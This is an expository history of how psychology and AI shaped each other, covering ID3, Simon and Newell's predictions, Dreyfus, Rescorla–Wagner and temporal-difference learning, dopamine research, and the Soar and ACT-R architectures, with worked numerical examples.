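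In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed the system into a program called ID3. He was trying to recognise lost positions in a chess endgame, and he later called Hunt's system the patriarch of the whole family of such programs. ID3 chooses each question with a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If a share p of the cards in a group belongs to the concept and a share q does not, the uncertainty of the group is

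−p log₂ p − q log₂ q

The uncertainty is 0 when all or none of the cards belong to the concept, and 1 when half of them do. Suppose the concept is "red squares", and a learner has seen three red squares, one red circle, three blue squares and one blue circle. Three of the eight cards belong, so the uncertainty is 0.95. ID3 calculates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible question, weighting each group of cards the question creates by its size.

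| Question | Groups | Uncertainty in each group | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red: 3 in, 1 out. Blue: 0 in, 4 out | 0.81 and 0 | 0.41 |
| Shape | Square: 3 in, 3 out. Circle: 0 in, 2 out | 1 and 0 | 0.75 |

Splitting the cards by colour leaves less uncertainty, so ID3 tests colour first. The blue cards need no further test, and a test of shape then sorts the red ones.

Quinlan's decision trees count as psychological AI by Gerd Gigerenzer's test, because Quinlan started from a system that psychologists had built to study how people form concepts. But the formula for choosing each question came from engineering, and Quinlan judged the trees by whether they classified positions correctly.

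### Four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), to American specialists in operations research, the mathematics of planning and management. He told the audience that their methods worked for problems they could state in numbers, but not for most of what executives do, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. He said heuristic programs would change that, and that machines that "think, that learn, and that create" already existed. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative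 statements about them.

The mathematician Richard Bellman thought it irresponsible to use such words about machines without defining them. Simon and Newell answered that they were using the words in exactly the same sense as when applied to people.

The evidence behind the forecasts was thin. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon supporting the music forecast by citing a computer at the University of Illinois whose compositions had pleased "a competent judge". Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a computer-chess researcher who laughed at the chess forecast because he knew too much about the game. The forecast came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Gigerenzer considers the date a smaller mistake than Simon's expectation that the program would win by thinking as chess masters do, since Deep Blue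 won mainly by the speed of its search.

Simon's forecast about psychology depended on his colleagues, many of whom were unwilling to adopt his approach. Even at his own university, younger psychologists he tried to recruit stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller shared many of Simon's ideas, had run no simulations of thought as late as 1969. Its computer was used for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists changed their minds only after small computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, and Simon found this convincing. He never gave up his predictions, though. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and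 said he would make them again for the same reasons.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, set out the general claim behind twenty years of programs. A physical symbol system combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which means the system can use the expression to affect the object or to adjust its own behaviour to the object. An expression can also stand for a process that the system can carry out. A general-purpose computer is a physical symbol system, and in their view so is a person.

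Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to act intelligently. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be such a system. They compared the hypothesis to the cell doctrine in biology, which is also a short, qualitative statement that guides research. They stressed that it could be false and that only empirical evidence could settle the question.

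The claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence needs different evidence from the claim that they are necessary. An intelligent program would support sufficiency, but a failed program would not refute it, because the failure could be blamed on poor organisation or a small machine. A single intelligent thing that worked without symbols would refute necessity, but the definition of a symbol system is so broad that such a thing would be hard to recognise. For example, a neural network simulated on an ordinary computer runs on a symbol system, even if nothing inside the network stands for "rook" the way an expression in the Logic Theorist stands for a theorem.

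### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the programme in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Shaw had worked, and again in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that skilled people do not follow rules. A driving instructor may tell a beginner to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver changes gear by feel. Rules also hold only in normal circumstances, and a rule-follower would need a further rule to judge whether circumstances are normal, then another to apply that one. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they have bodies and have grown up in a world that already makes sense to them.

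Dreyfus found support in Newell and Simon's own records. A chess player thinking aloud said he noticed an undefended rook, and then began to work through possible moves. The program could imitate this search, but Dreyfus wanted to know how the player had noticed the rook, out of everything on the board, before the search began.

Newell and Simon had never claimed that people consciously recite the rules in a program, so the driver's feeling that no rule is involved proves little. They also held that a sudden insight is compatible with a gradual, step-by-step search. Simon's fullest answer to such objections came from experiments with William Chase in 1973. Chess masters who saw a position from a real game for a few seconds could reconstruct far more of it than beginners could, but the advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed randomly. Simon concluded that masters have stored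 a huge number of familiar patterns, and that intuition is the recognition of one of them. A program can represent this as a rule to consider a particular move when a particular pattern appears.

Chase and Simon's result explains how the player noticed the rook better than anything Dreyfus offered, but it also supports part of his point. If expertise is largely pattern recognition, asking experts for their rules will miss much of it, because they can report what they noticed but not how they noticed it. Simon had planned to write down experts' heuristics, but the programs that later recognised images and conversed learned to do so from examples. Dreyfus was also right about the pace of progress, and right that deciding what is relevant was an unsolved problem, as Simon and Newell's remarks about the tennis tournament confirm.

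Hubert Dreyfus was wrong about what computers could do. He took the failures of the early programs as evidence of a limit, and in 1967 a chess program called Mac Hack beat him. Computers without bodies now converse fluently about almost anything, including driving. They use exact arithmetic, so in one sense they follow rules at every step, but nobody wrote those rules by asking skilled speakers how they talk.

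## From conditioning experiments to reinforcement learning, 1972–1998

While Newell and Simon were recording people thinking aloud, other psychologists were still conditioning animals. In the late 1960s they discovered that an animal may learn almost nothing from a signal that reliably comes before a shock. Leon Kamin taught rats that one signal meant a shock was coming, then presented a new signal together with the old one before each shock. When he tested the new signal alone, the rats showed little fear of it, but rats trained with both signals from the start did fear it. This effect is called blocking because the earlier learning blocks the later.

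Blocking is evidence against the old assumption that two events become linked whenever they occur close together in time. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that in later experiments, changing the size or kind of the outcome restored learning about the added signal. Animals seem to learn when an outcome surprises them.

Robert Rescorla reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Gallistel (2025) describes Rescorla's control condition, in which the outcome is equally likely at every moment, with or without the signal. If the signal is a tone and the outcome is a shock, many shocks coincide with the tone, but the animals don't learn to fear it because it doesn't help them predict when a shock will come.

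### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the role of surprise into an equation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a signal, roughly how strongly the animal expects the outcome when the signal appears, and ΔV is the change in V after one trial. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, or 0 if no outcome follows. ΣV is the total strength of all the signals present on that trial. The rates α and β depend on how noticeable the signal and the outcome are. The difference in brackets, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error.

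Suppose αβ is 0.5 and food, with a λ of 1, follows a light on three trials. On the fourth trial, a tone sounds along with the light.

| Trial | Signals | ΣV before | Prediction error | V of light after | V of tone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Light | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | Light and tone | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

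Without the earlier training, ΣV would have been 0 when the light and tone first appeared together, and the tone would have gained 0.5, eight times as much. More trials wouldn't close the gap, because in both cases the two strengths now add up to 1, so the error is 0 and learning stops.

The rule also predicts that a signal can lose strength even when food follows it on every trial. If an experimenter trains the light and the tone separately until each has a strength of 1, and then presents both together before the usual food, ΣV is 2 and the error is −1, so each signal should lose 0.5. Animals do respond less to each signal after such training.

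The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the form of the delta rule, with αβ as the learning rate, λ as the target and ΣV as the output. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, call the two "nearly identical" and find this unsurprising, since the psychologists and the engineers faced similar demands. By Gerd Gigerenzer's test, neither group borrowed the rule from the other, because the engineers published first and the psychologists were trying to explain experiments on animals. The resemblance gave Sutton and Barto a reason to think that a better theory of conditioning might also be a better algorithm.

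The rule treats a trial as a single event, so it makes no prediction about the delay between the signal and the food, although the delay strongly affects how well animals learn. It also makes the wrong prediction about second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a new signal from an old one. Suppose a bell accompanies the trained light, whose V is 0.875, and no food follows. Now λ is 0, the error is −0.875, and the bell's strength falls from 0 to about −0.44. The rule therefore predicts that the animal will treat the bell as a sign that no food is coming. Instead, animals begin to respond to the bell as if it signaled food.

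### The temporal-difference error

Sutton and Barto dropped the trial and computed an error at every moment:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this step, and V is a prediction of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than the prediction V(now), because a reward arrives or the next moment looks more promising, δ is positive and V(now) rises.

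In this example, a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then food worth 1 arrives, and nothing follows the food. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the predictions for the light and the tone both start at 0.

| | Error when the tone comes on | V of light after | Error when the food comes | V of tone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
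| Trial 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |

On the second trial the light gains strength before the food arrives, only because the tone already predicts food. The method handles second-order conditioning in the same way. If a bell now precedes the tone and the experimenter withholds the food, the error when the tone comes on is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the bell gains about 0.34. The tone's strength drops to 0.375 when no food follows.

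After enough ordinary trials, V settles at 1 for the tone and 0.9 for the light. Only the light then causes an error, because nothing predicts it, while the tone and the food cause none. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used a similar method when it corrected the score of one position using the score of a later one.

In Sutton and Barto's first model, from 1981, only a change in the total signal counted as reinforcement, so food strengthened associations when it arrived and weakened them when it ended. Their simulations used very long deliveries of food, which hid the problem. John Moore and colleagues tried shorter ones in 1986 and found that if the signal and the food ended together, as in a standard experiment, the model learned no positive association. In the 1987 version, the presence of food is itself reinforcing, which r represents in the formula.

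Both versions also give each signal a trace, a record that fades over a few moments and marks the signal's connection as open to change, so food can strengthen the connection after the signal has ended. The 1987 simulations covered blocking, second-order conditioning and the effect of delay. Other researchers had also confirmed a new prediction of the 1981 model in the laboratory.

### Klopf, the actor and the critic

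Harry Klopf of the US Air Force set Sutton and Barto on this path. In 1972 he proposed that a nerve cell is a hedonist, for which excitation acts as pleasure and inhibition as pain, and that it strengthens the connections whose activity led to more excitation. He thought that researchers who trained networks on correct answers had lost sight of the main point of adaptive behaviour, which is to get something from the world. Sutton met Klopf's ideas as a psychology student, and Barto was working on a project at the University of Massachusetts that explored them. They led the two to look for machines that learned by the law of effect. Sutton and Barto say that Klopf's work "strongly influenced" their 1981 model of conditioning.

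In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson applied the idea to a control problem. A pole is hinged to a cart on a short track, and the program must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The program receives no feedback until the pole falls too far or the cart hits the end of the track. It then gets a score of −1, but the push that caused the failure may have come long before.

Their program had two parts. The critic learned to predict failure from the position and movement of the cart and pole, and the other part, later named the actor, chose the pushes, partly at random. Suppose the critic's prediction is −0.6, the program pushes left, and the prediction for the new situation is −0.2. With γ at 0.95, the error is 0 + 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = 0.41. The positive error strengthens the actor's tendency to push left in that situation, although no reward has arrived and the attempt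 may still end in failure. The critic thus provides feedback at each step, which the score alone does not, and this eases the credit assignment problem that Minsky's SNARC could not solve.

The actor learns by something like operant conditioning and the critic by something like classical conditioning. The likeness reflects the history of the work. Sutton and Barto report that the critic's algorithm was closely related to their 1981 model of conditioning, and that the 1987 model was a minor variant of the critic's algorithm. Within six years, the same mathematics was used in a theory of animal learning, then in a control program, and then in a theory of animal learning again.

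### What control theory contributed

Much of modern reinforcement learning comes from outside psychology. In the 1950s Richard Bellman, the mathematician who later objected to Simon's talk of thinking machines, worked out how to make a series of decisions whose consequences unfold over time. He described a problem as a set of situations, or states, with actions that lead from one to another and a reward for each step. The value of a state is the most that any action there can offer, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Bellman's method of computing these values, dynamic programming, works through all the states and requires full knowledge of where each action leads.

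Christopher Watkins joined the two traditions in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. His method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q for each action in each state, and updates it after every step:

change in Q(state, action) = rate × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(state, action)]

Suppose a robot in a maze turns left at a junction, where turning left has a Q of 2. It finds no reward and arrives at a place whose two exits have Qs of 10 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the bracket is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so at a rate of 0.5 the Q for turning left rises to 5.5. The calculation uses the 10 even if the robot then takes the worse exit to explore. The robot can therefore learn the best way to behave while acting differently, and it needs no map. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof that the estimates converge on the true values, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every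 state and gradually lowers its rate.

The actor-critic system depended on both control theory and psychology. Control theory supplied the definition of the problem, the idea of value and the tools for proving that a method works. Psychology supplied learning by trial and error, the idea that a signal which predicts reward becomes rewarding itself, and many experiments against which Sutton and Barto could check their equations.

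Gigerenzer is wrong that textbooks cover behaviourist theories only for comparison. Sutton and Barto, who published the best-known textbook on reinforcement learning in 1998, had built an algorithm from a theory of conditioning fifteen years earlier. This is a large exception, because reinforcement learning was later used to train the Go program AlphaGo Zero and became part of the training of chatbots.

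### Shaping and latent learning

Programmers also borrowed shaping from B. F. Skinner, who rewarded small steps towards the behaviour he wanted. A program rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time without finding it, so programmers added small rewards for progress. But a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for getting closer to its destination, and not penalised for moving away, learned to ride in circles.

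In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to prevent this. The programmer gives every state a number, Φ, for how promising it looks, and adds γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to the reward for each step. With γ at 1, moving from a state rated 3 to one rated 4 adds 1, moving back subtracts 1, and returning to the starting state adds nothing overall. They proved that rewards of this form never change which behaviour is best. Skinner's work with pigeons inspired the practice, and the proof uses Bellman's framework.

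Edward Tolman studied latent learning in rats that explored a maze before it held any food. A basic temporal-difference learner would gain nothing from such exploration, because every prediction starts at 0 and no reward arrives, so every error is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0. Sutton's Dyna programs, introduced in 1990, also record where each action leads. When a reward turns up, the program replays remembered steps to spread the new value back through the maze without walking it again. Tolman would have recognised this record as a kind of map, though Sutton was at least as interested in how a program could plan.

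### The dopamine evidence

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague reported that the error in Sutton and Barto's equation seemed to exist in the brain. They drew on recordings from dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrains of macaque monkeys. Researchers had already linked dopamine to reward. The findings, which Dudhabhate and Costa summarise, closely match the worked example. The neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived (δ = 1 in the example) or when a signal that predicted reward appeared unexpectedly (δ = 0.81). They did not respond to a fully expected reward (δ = 0), and they fired less than usual when an expected reward failed to come (δ = −1).

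This correlation doesn't prove that dopamine causes learning, so Steinberg and colleagues later tested whether it does. They used pulses of light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about the added signal, which blocking normally prevents. The artificial burst of dopamine apparently had the same effect as the missing surprise.

Still, only 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons that Schultz and his colleagues recorded behaved in this way, and researchers have since found dopamine neurons with quite different patterns. In 2013 a group reported that dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the standard model's prediction error should stay at 0. Defenders of the theory can account for this rise by changing how the model measures closeness to the goal. Gershman, Assad and colleagues concede in *Explaining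 dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024) that the theory in its original form is "probably too simple".

The dopamine finding is not evidence that psychology shaped the algorithm, because the algorithm came first. Neuroscientists borrowed it from computer science to explain the brain. If they were right, Sutton and Barto had used behaviour alone to find a method that had also evolved in the brain.

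### Gallistel's objections about time

The psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued that theories of this type misrepresent time. *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2025) sets out Gallistel's case, although Gershman himself has defended learning from errors. One problem is timescale invariance. If an experimenter triples both the delay between tone and food and the gap between trials, animals need about the same number of pairings as before, so no particular delay is the right one for forming an association. Lengthening the gap alone speeds up learning, but in Gershman's simulations of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, doubling it made virtually no difference.

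Another problem comes from dividing time into slices. Suppose food arrives on average once in every ten seconds of tone. The chance of food is 1 in 10 in any one-second slice and 1 in 100 in a tenth of a second. As the slices shrink, the chance falls towards 0 whether the tone is on or off, and so does the difference the animal is supposed to learn. With large slices, two deliveries may fall into the same slice. Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed in 2000 that animals instead estimate rates, such as deliveries per minute, and respond when the rate during the tone is sufficiently higher than the background rate.

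Gershman accepts much of this but argues that Gallistel's objections leave the idea of learning from errors largely intact. He shows that a rule very like Rescorla and Wagner's can estimate such rates. On his account, the step from learning to behaviour has to change, so that the animal compares the rate during the signal with the background rate.

### Mice that learned more from fewer rewards

The most direct challenge comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues trained thirsty mice to expect a drop of sugar water about a second after a short tone. They varied only the gap between trials, and counted how many pairings each mouse needed before it began to lick when it heard the tone.

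| Gap between trials | Pairings per day | Pairings needed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 |
| 1 minute | 50 | 94 |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 16.7 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 8.8 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 3.6 |

When rewards came up to ten minutes apart, mice needed roughly an hour and a half of training, however many rewards they got. At one-minute intervals, nine out of ten trials were in effect wasted. The pattern did not hold when rewards were an hour apart, and mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the 1.3 the trend implied. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule as licking, and so did learning in mice trained to expect a shock.

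Burke and colleagues tested several other explanations for the advantage of long gaps between trials. Mice that had only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly as those that had fifty, so the advantage did not come from having few trials or from sleeping between them. Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not help. Extra tones during the long gaps did no harm. When the researchers gave mice unsignalled chocolate milk between the sugar-water trials, learning took 12 pairings. The trend implied 8.5 if only sugar water counted and 26.8 if all rewards did, so learning speed depends mostly on the gap between rewards of the same kind.

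They also withheld the sugar water on half the trials. This would normally be expected to make learning from the tone harder, but the mice needed only 45 rewards to learn instead of 94. Their dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, while the dip in dopamine that should accompany a missing reward appeared only after 107. In the standard temporal-difference model, the dip should appear as soon as the animal expects the reward.

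Namboodiri's group explains all this with a model in which animals learn backwards from rewards. At each reward, the animal updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before the reward. It then uses the overall frequencies of rewards and tones to work out how often the reward follows the tone. Both estimates have to cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards are ten times rarer, each one must count ten times as much.

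The backward-looking model fitted the licking better than the best version of temporal-difference learning, scoring 347 against 446 (lower is better). But when Burke and colleagues let the learning rate in a temporal-difference model grow with the gap between rewards, it scored 353, close to the backward-looking model. They reject this change as ad hoc, and the modified model still did not reproduce the dopamine responses at the end of training. The results refute the model with a fixed learning rate, at least for this task. They are weaker evidence against learning from errors in general, particularly since some groups had only five or six mice.

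*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, a related study from the same laboratory, examined the steady climb in dopamine in mice running down a virtual corridor towards a reward. The climb appeared when the gaps between runs were short but not when they were long, so here too the time between rewards changed the signal.

### The defenders' reply

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, had already tested an earlier version of the backward-looking model. They taught mice that a smell, odour A, brought water three times out of four. Some mice then received extra water without warning, and their licking and dopamine responses to odour A declined. Others got the same extra water, but only after a different smell. Their licking at odour A did not decline, and their dopamine response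 to it fell much less.

Under the backward-looking model, the two groups should be nearly the same, because odour A preceded the same share of rewards in both. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 settings of the model, and none produced the observed difference. Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference through the term V(now). Unannounced water raises the value of the waiting period, so the arrival of odour A is a smaller improvement. If another smell announces the extra water, the value of the waiting period stays lower.

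This explanation depends on what we assume the mouse knows while it waits. In the version that worked best, the mouse grows more confident as the seconds pass that the next trial is about to begin. Modellers can choose among many such assumptions, and earlier attempts had failed because of poor choices. But Qian and colleagues report that a small neural network, trained only with the temporal-difference error on the same sequence of smells and water, developed much the same representation without having it built in.

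They also acknowledge that temporal-difference models with fixed learning rates lack timescale invariance. Their paper came out before the spacing experiments and doesn't explain them, while Burke and colleagues did not repeat the test with the extra smell. Each side has a result that the other's current model cannot produce.

The dispute does not affect how well temporal-difference learning works in machines, since a program need not learn as a mouse does, but it may give programmers new ideas to borrow. eLife's *A matter of time*, on experiments by Justin Harris and Gallistel, connects the neglect of timing in associative theories with AI's trouble predicting events in real time. According to Nautilus' *New Theory of Learning Upends the Lessons of Pavlov’s Dog* (2026), Namboodiri plans to apply his research to AI next, and thinks that a model built on his findings could "potentially learn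 more quickly from fewer experiences".

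## Cognitive architectures since 1973

Rescorla and Wagner's rule explains one kind of learning, and Allen Newell feared that psychology was accumulating theories of similarly narrow scope. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) commented on a set of conference papers that he admired individually but could not fit together. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the moon illusion to the clustering of words in recall, and 24 either-or questions that guided their research, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. He doubted that another thirty years of the same work would produce a science of the mind.

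One of Newell's examples was an experiment in which people hear different items in each ear at the same time. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items pair by pair. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers about this over 18 years, and a new article had just offered another explanation. Newell thought such disputes never ended because people can do the same task by different methods. A theory therefore needs a control structure, an account of what determines the next mental step. Without one, somebody can always propose another method that would produce the same results.

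He suggested three remedies: complete simulations of a task, many studies of a single complex task such as chess, or a single program that would perform all the small laboratory tasks and take in the instructions for each. He spent much of the rest of his life on the last idea. (Centaur, a language model trained on data from many psychological experiments, is a recent attempt at similar breadth.)

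### Production systems

The only model of human control processes that Newell knew of was the production system, which consists of if-then rules and a working memory that describes the present situation. When a rule's condition matches the contents of working memory, the rule can act, and its action changes the situation for the next round. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, reproduce an example by Newell and Simon, a thermostat with four rules:

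- If the temperature is between 70° and 72°, stop.
- If it is below 32°, call for repairs and turn on an electric heater.
- If it is below 70° and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If it is above 72° and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

At 65° with the furnace off, only the rule for turning on the furnace applies. At 30° with the furnace off, the repair rule applies too, so the system needs a way to choose between them. A cognitive architecture fixes how the system makes this choice, what types of memory it has, and how it learns. The programmer supplies the rules for a particular task.

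The mathematician Emil Post introduced production rules in 1943 to study logic, and Newell later adopted them as a theory of thought. Psychologists therefore borrowed the formalism from logic, but they based the architectures they built with it on findings about the mind.

### Soar

Newell and his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar in the early 1980s. Its rules propose, evaluate and carry out operators, a term the General Problem Solver also used for permitted moves. In each cycle, all the rules that match working memory fire together, and Soar then selects one operator. If the rules propose no operator, do not determine which of several to select, or do not specify how to carry out the selected one, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to resolve the impasse, and works on it with the same cycle.

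Suppose the task is to get exactly one litre into a three-litre jug, using a five-litre jug and a tap. Both jugs start empty, and Soar's rules propose filling either one. No rule ranks one move above the other, so Soar reaches an impasse and creates a substate in which it can try out the moves in working memory. There it can reach the goal in four moves by filling the small jug, pouring it into the large one, refilling the small jug, and topping up the large one, which takes two litres and leaves one in the small jug. The substate produces a preference for filling the small jug first, which resolves the impasse.

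Soar then creates a new rule that links the relevant facts directly to the result, a process called chunking. Here, the rule is to prefer filling the small jug if both jugs are empty and the goal is one litre in the small jug. *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, an early account of a Soar program that learned from instruction, explains that the new rule supplies the result directly when a similar situation arises, so the impasse does not recur.

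Soar learns such a rule from one experience, faster than people do. Laird (2022) reports in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that to model human skill learning closely, his group had to modify Soar so that it used a rule only after learning it several times. Soar's developers have also added a semantic memory for facts, an episodic memory that records snapshots of working memory, and temporal-difference learning.

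### ACT-R

The psychologist John Anderson introduced ACT-R in 1993 as a revision of his earlier theories. The R stands for "rational", because he assumed that evolution had adapted human memory and decision making to the environment. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes separate modules for vision, hand movements, memory and goals. Each module has one or more buffers, each of which holds one item at a time. ACT-R's rules respond only to what is in the buffers, and they fire one at a time, about every 50 milliseconds.

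ACT-R separates declarative memory, which holds facts such as 3 + 4 = 7, from procedural memory, which holds rules. Suppose someone has learned to answer "7" to the word "vanilla". When the word appears, one rule triggers a search of declarative memory for the number paired with it. The fact "vanilla–7" is placed in the memory's buffer, and a second rule triggers typing 7. ACT-R then combines the two rules into one that triggers typing 7 whenever the word is "vanilla", so the person no longer has to recall the fact first.

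Unlike Soar, ACT-R adopts the new rule gradually. The rule's estimated chance of success starts at 0, and each time ACT-R re-creates the rule, the estimate moves 5 per cent of the way towards that of the old rule, so it takes 14 repetitions to get halfway. The update formula is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, as Anderson and colleagues note.

Declarative memory has its own equation for how available a fact is:

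B = ln Σ t^(−d)

B is the fact's base-level activation, t is the time since each past use, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. If someone used a fact 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, the two uses contribute 4^(−0.5) = 0.5 and 100^(−0.5) = 0.1. The sum is 0.6, so B = ln 0.6, or about −0.51. Each use's contribution shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly.

The full activation also includes a bonus for facts related to what the person is attending to. Activation determines both the chance of recall and how long recall takes. Modellers usually have to choose a recall threshold for each task. The table assumes a threshold of −1, no bonus, and typical values for the other settings.

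| Past uses of the fact | Sum | B | Chance of recall | Time to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 100 seconds ago | 0.6 | −0.51 | 77% | 0.21 s |
| 100 seconds ago only | 0.1 | −2.30 | 4% | 1.29 s |
| 100 and 196 seconds ago | 0.17 | −1.76 | 13% | 0.75 s |

The last row shows the first fact after another 96 seconds without use. The equation therefore predicts that people recall a fact faster and more reliably if they have used it often or recently.

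### Tests against people

In one experiment, people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Some characters and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. In ACT-R, a word linked to more facts helps recall of each one less, so sentences with shared characters and places should take longer to recognise. Practice should speed up recognition of all the sentences without removing this difference. Anderson and colleagues found both effects, with a correlation of .986 between predicted and observed times. The two numbers they estimated from these data only shift and stretch the time scale, so they could not have improved the correlation. But the remaining settings came from earlier experiments of the same kind, and Anderson and colleagues class such tests as "postdiction" because the data came first.

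*Practice and Retention* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1999) tested the same equation over longer periods, with up to 240 trials and gaps of up to 400 days. Participants memorised facts such as the two times when someone went skydiving, then learned a rule connecting the times and used it to predict one from the other. For an earlier experiment with this task, the equation accounted for 98.6 per cent of the variation in response times, including people's slow start each morning. To get this fit, the researchers had to assume that the mental clock slows down after a session, so that the time until the next day counted as fewer than 10 rounds of practice, compared with 32 in the session itself. They suggested that the number of intervening events may matter more than the hours. If so, the t in the equation is not simply clock time, and the theory needs another number to convert one into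 the other.

ACT-R can apply only one rule at a time, so it also predicts a delay of up to 50 milliseconds when two tasks need the rule system at the same moment. People trained on two simple tasks, one answered by hand and the other by voice, took 279 and 445 milliseconds when they did the tasks separately and 283 and 456 when they did them together. An ACT-R model reproduced this result because the two tasks need the rule system at different moments. Other researchers varied the timing and put the worst delay between 20 and 40 milliseconds, which is consistent with the limit but can also be explained without it.

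The most ambitious test came closest to what Newell had asked for, because the program had to take in instructions. Sixteen people learned to identify aircraft on a simulated US Navy radar screen. On average they identified 12.1 of the 32 identifiable aircraft in the first six-minute scenario and 30.4 in the twentieth. Anderson and colleagues gave their model the same 13 instructions as the participants, in simplified English. At first the model looked up each instruction before acting, but it gradually merged its rules until it could skip the look-ups. Its time for one of the final key presses fell from 1.738 to 0.300 seconds. The model's times for the different parts of the task were close to people's. The researchers fitted only two of eleven settings to the data, but they assumed that the model remembered its instructions perfectly.

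ACT-R and Soar have grown more alike. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a colleague of Anderson's, described what the two architectures share as the Common Model of Cognition. It has perception, working memory, declarative memory, procedural memory and movement, joined in a cycle that selects one action about every 50 milliseconds. Planning has no separate module and has to arise from many such cycles. The main remaining difference is that ACT-R limits working memory to a few buffers, whereas Soar sets no limit. Laird attributes many of the differences to the designers' aims, which were to model people with ACT-R and to build capable agents with Soar. The agreement is less impressive because both architectures came out of the same university and started from Newell's production systems.

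### Why the approach stayed small in AI

The architectures did have practical uses. Mathematics tutoring programs compare each step a student takes with the steps their rules could produce, so they can give a hint at the right point and track what the student has mastered. The US military used Soar to simulate pilots in training exercises. *Beyond the past* (2025) applies ACT-R's memory equations to music recommendation. It uses how recently and how often a listener played each track to estimate how easily the listener would recall it.

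Researchers built hundreds of architectures, but over the last few decades AI largely lost interest in them. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to two limitations. Programmers had to write many rules in advance, and the rules worked only where logical statements could describe the situation. Perception was another weakness. ACT-R simulates how long a person takes to look at an object and what they will notice, but it does not recognise the object from an image. Its developers expected this approximation to fail at some point.

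The architectures also leave modellers a lot of freedom. Newell pointed out in 1973 that almost any method can be programmed within any control structure, so a model's good fit may come more from the rules its modeller wrote than from the architecture. ACT-R's modellers set the recall threshold separately for each task. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a critique by an outsider, argues that the theory's definition is spread over many texts and changes between them without explanation.

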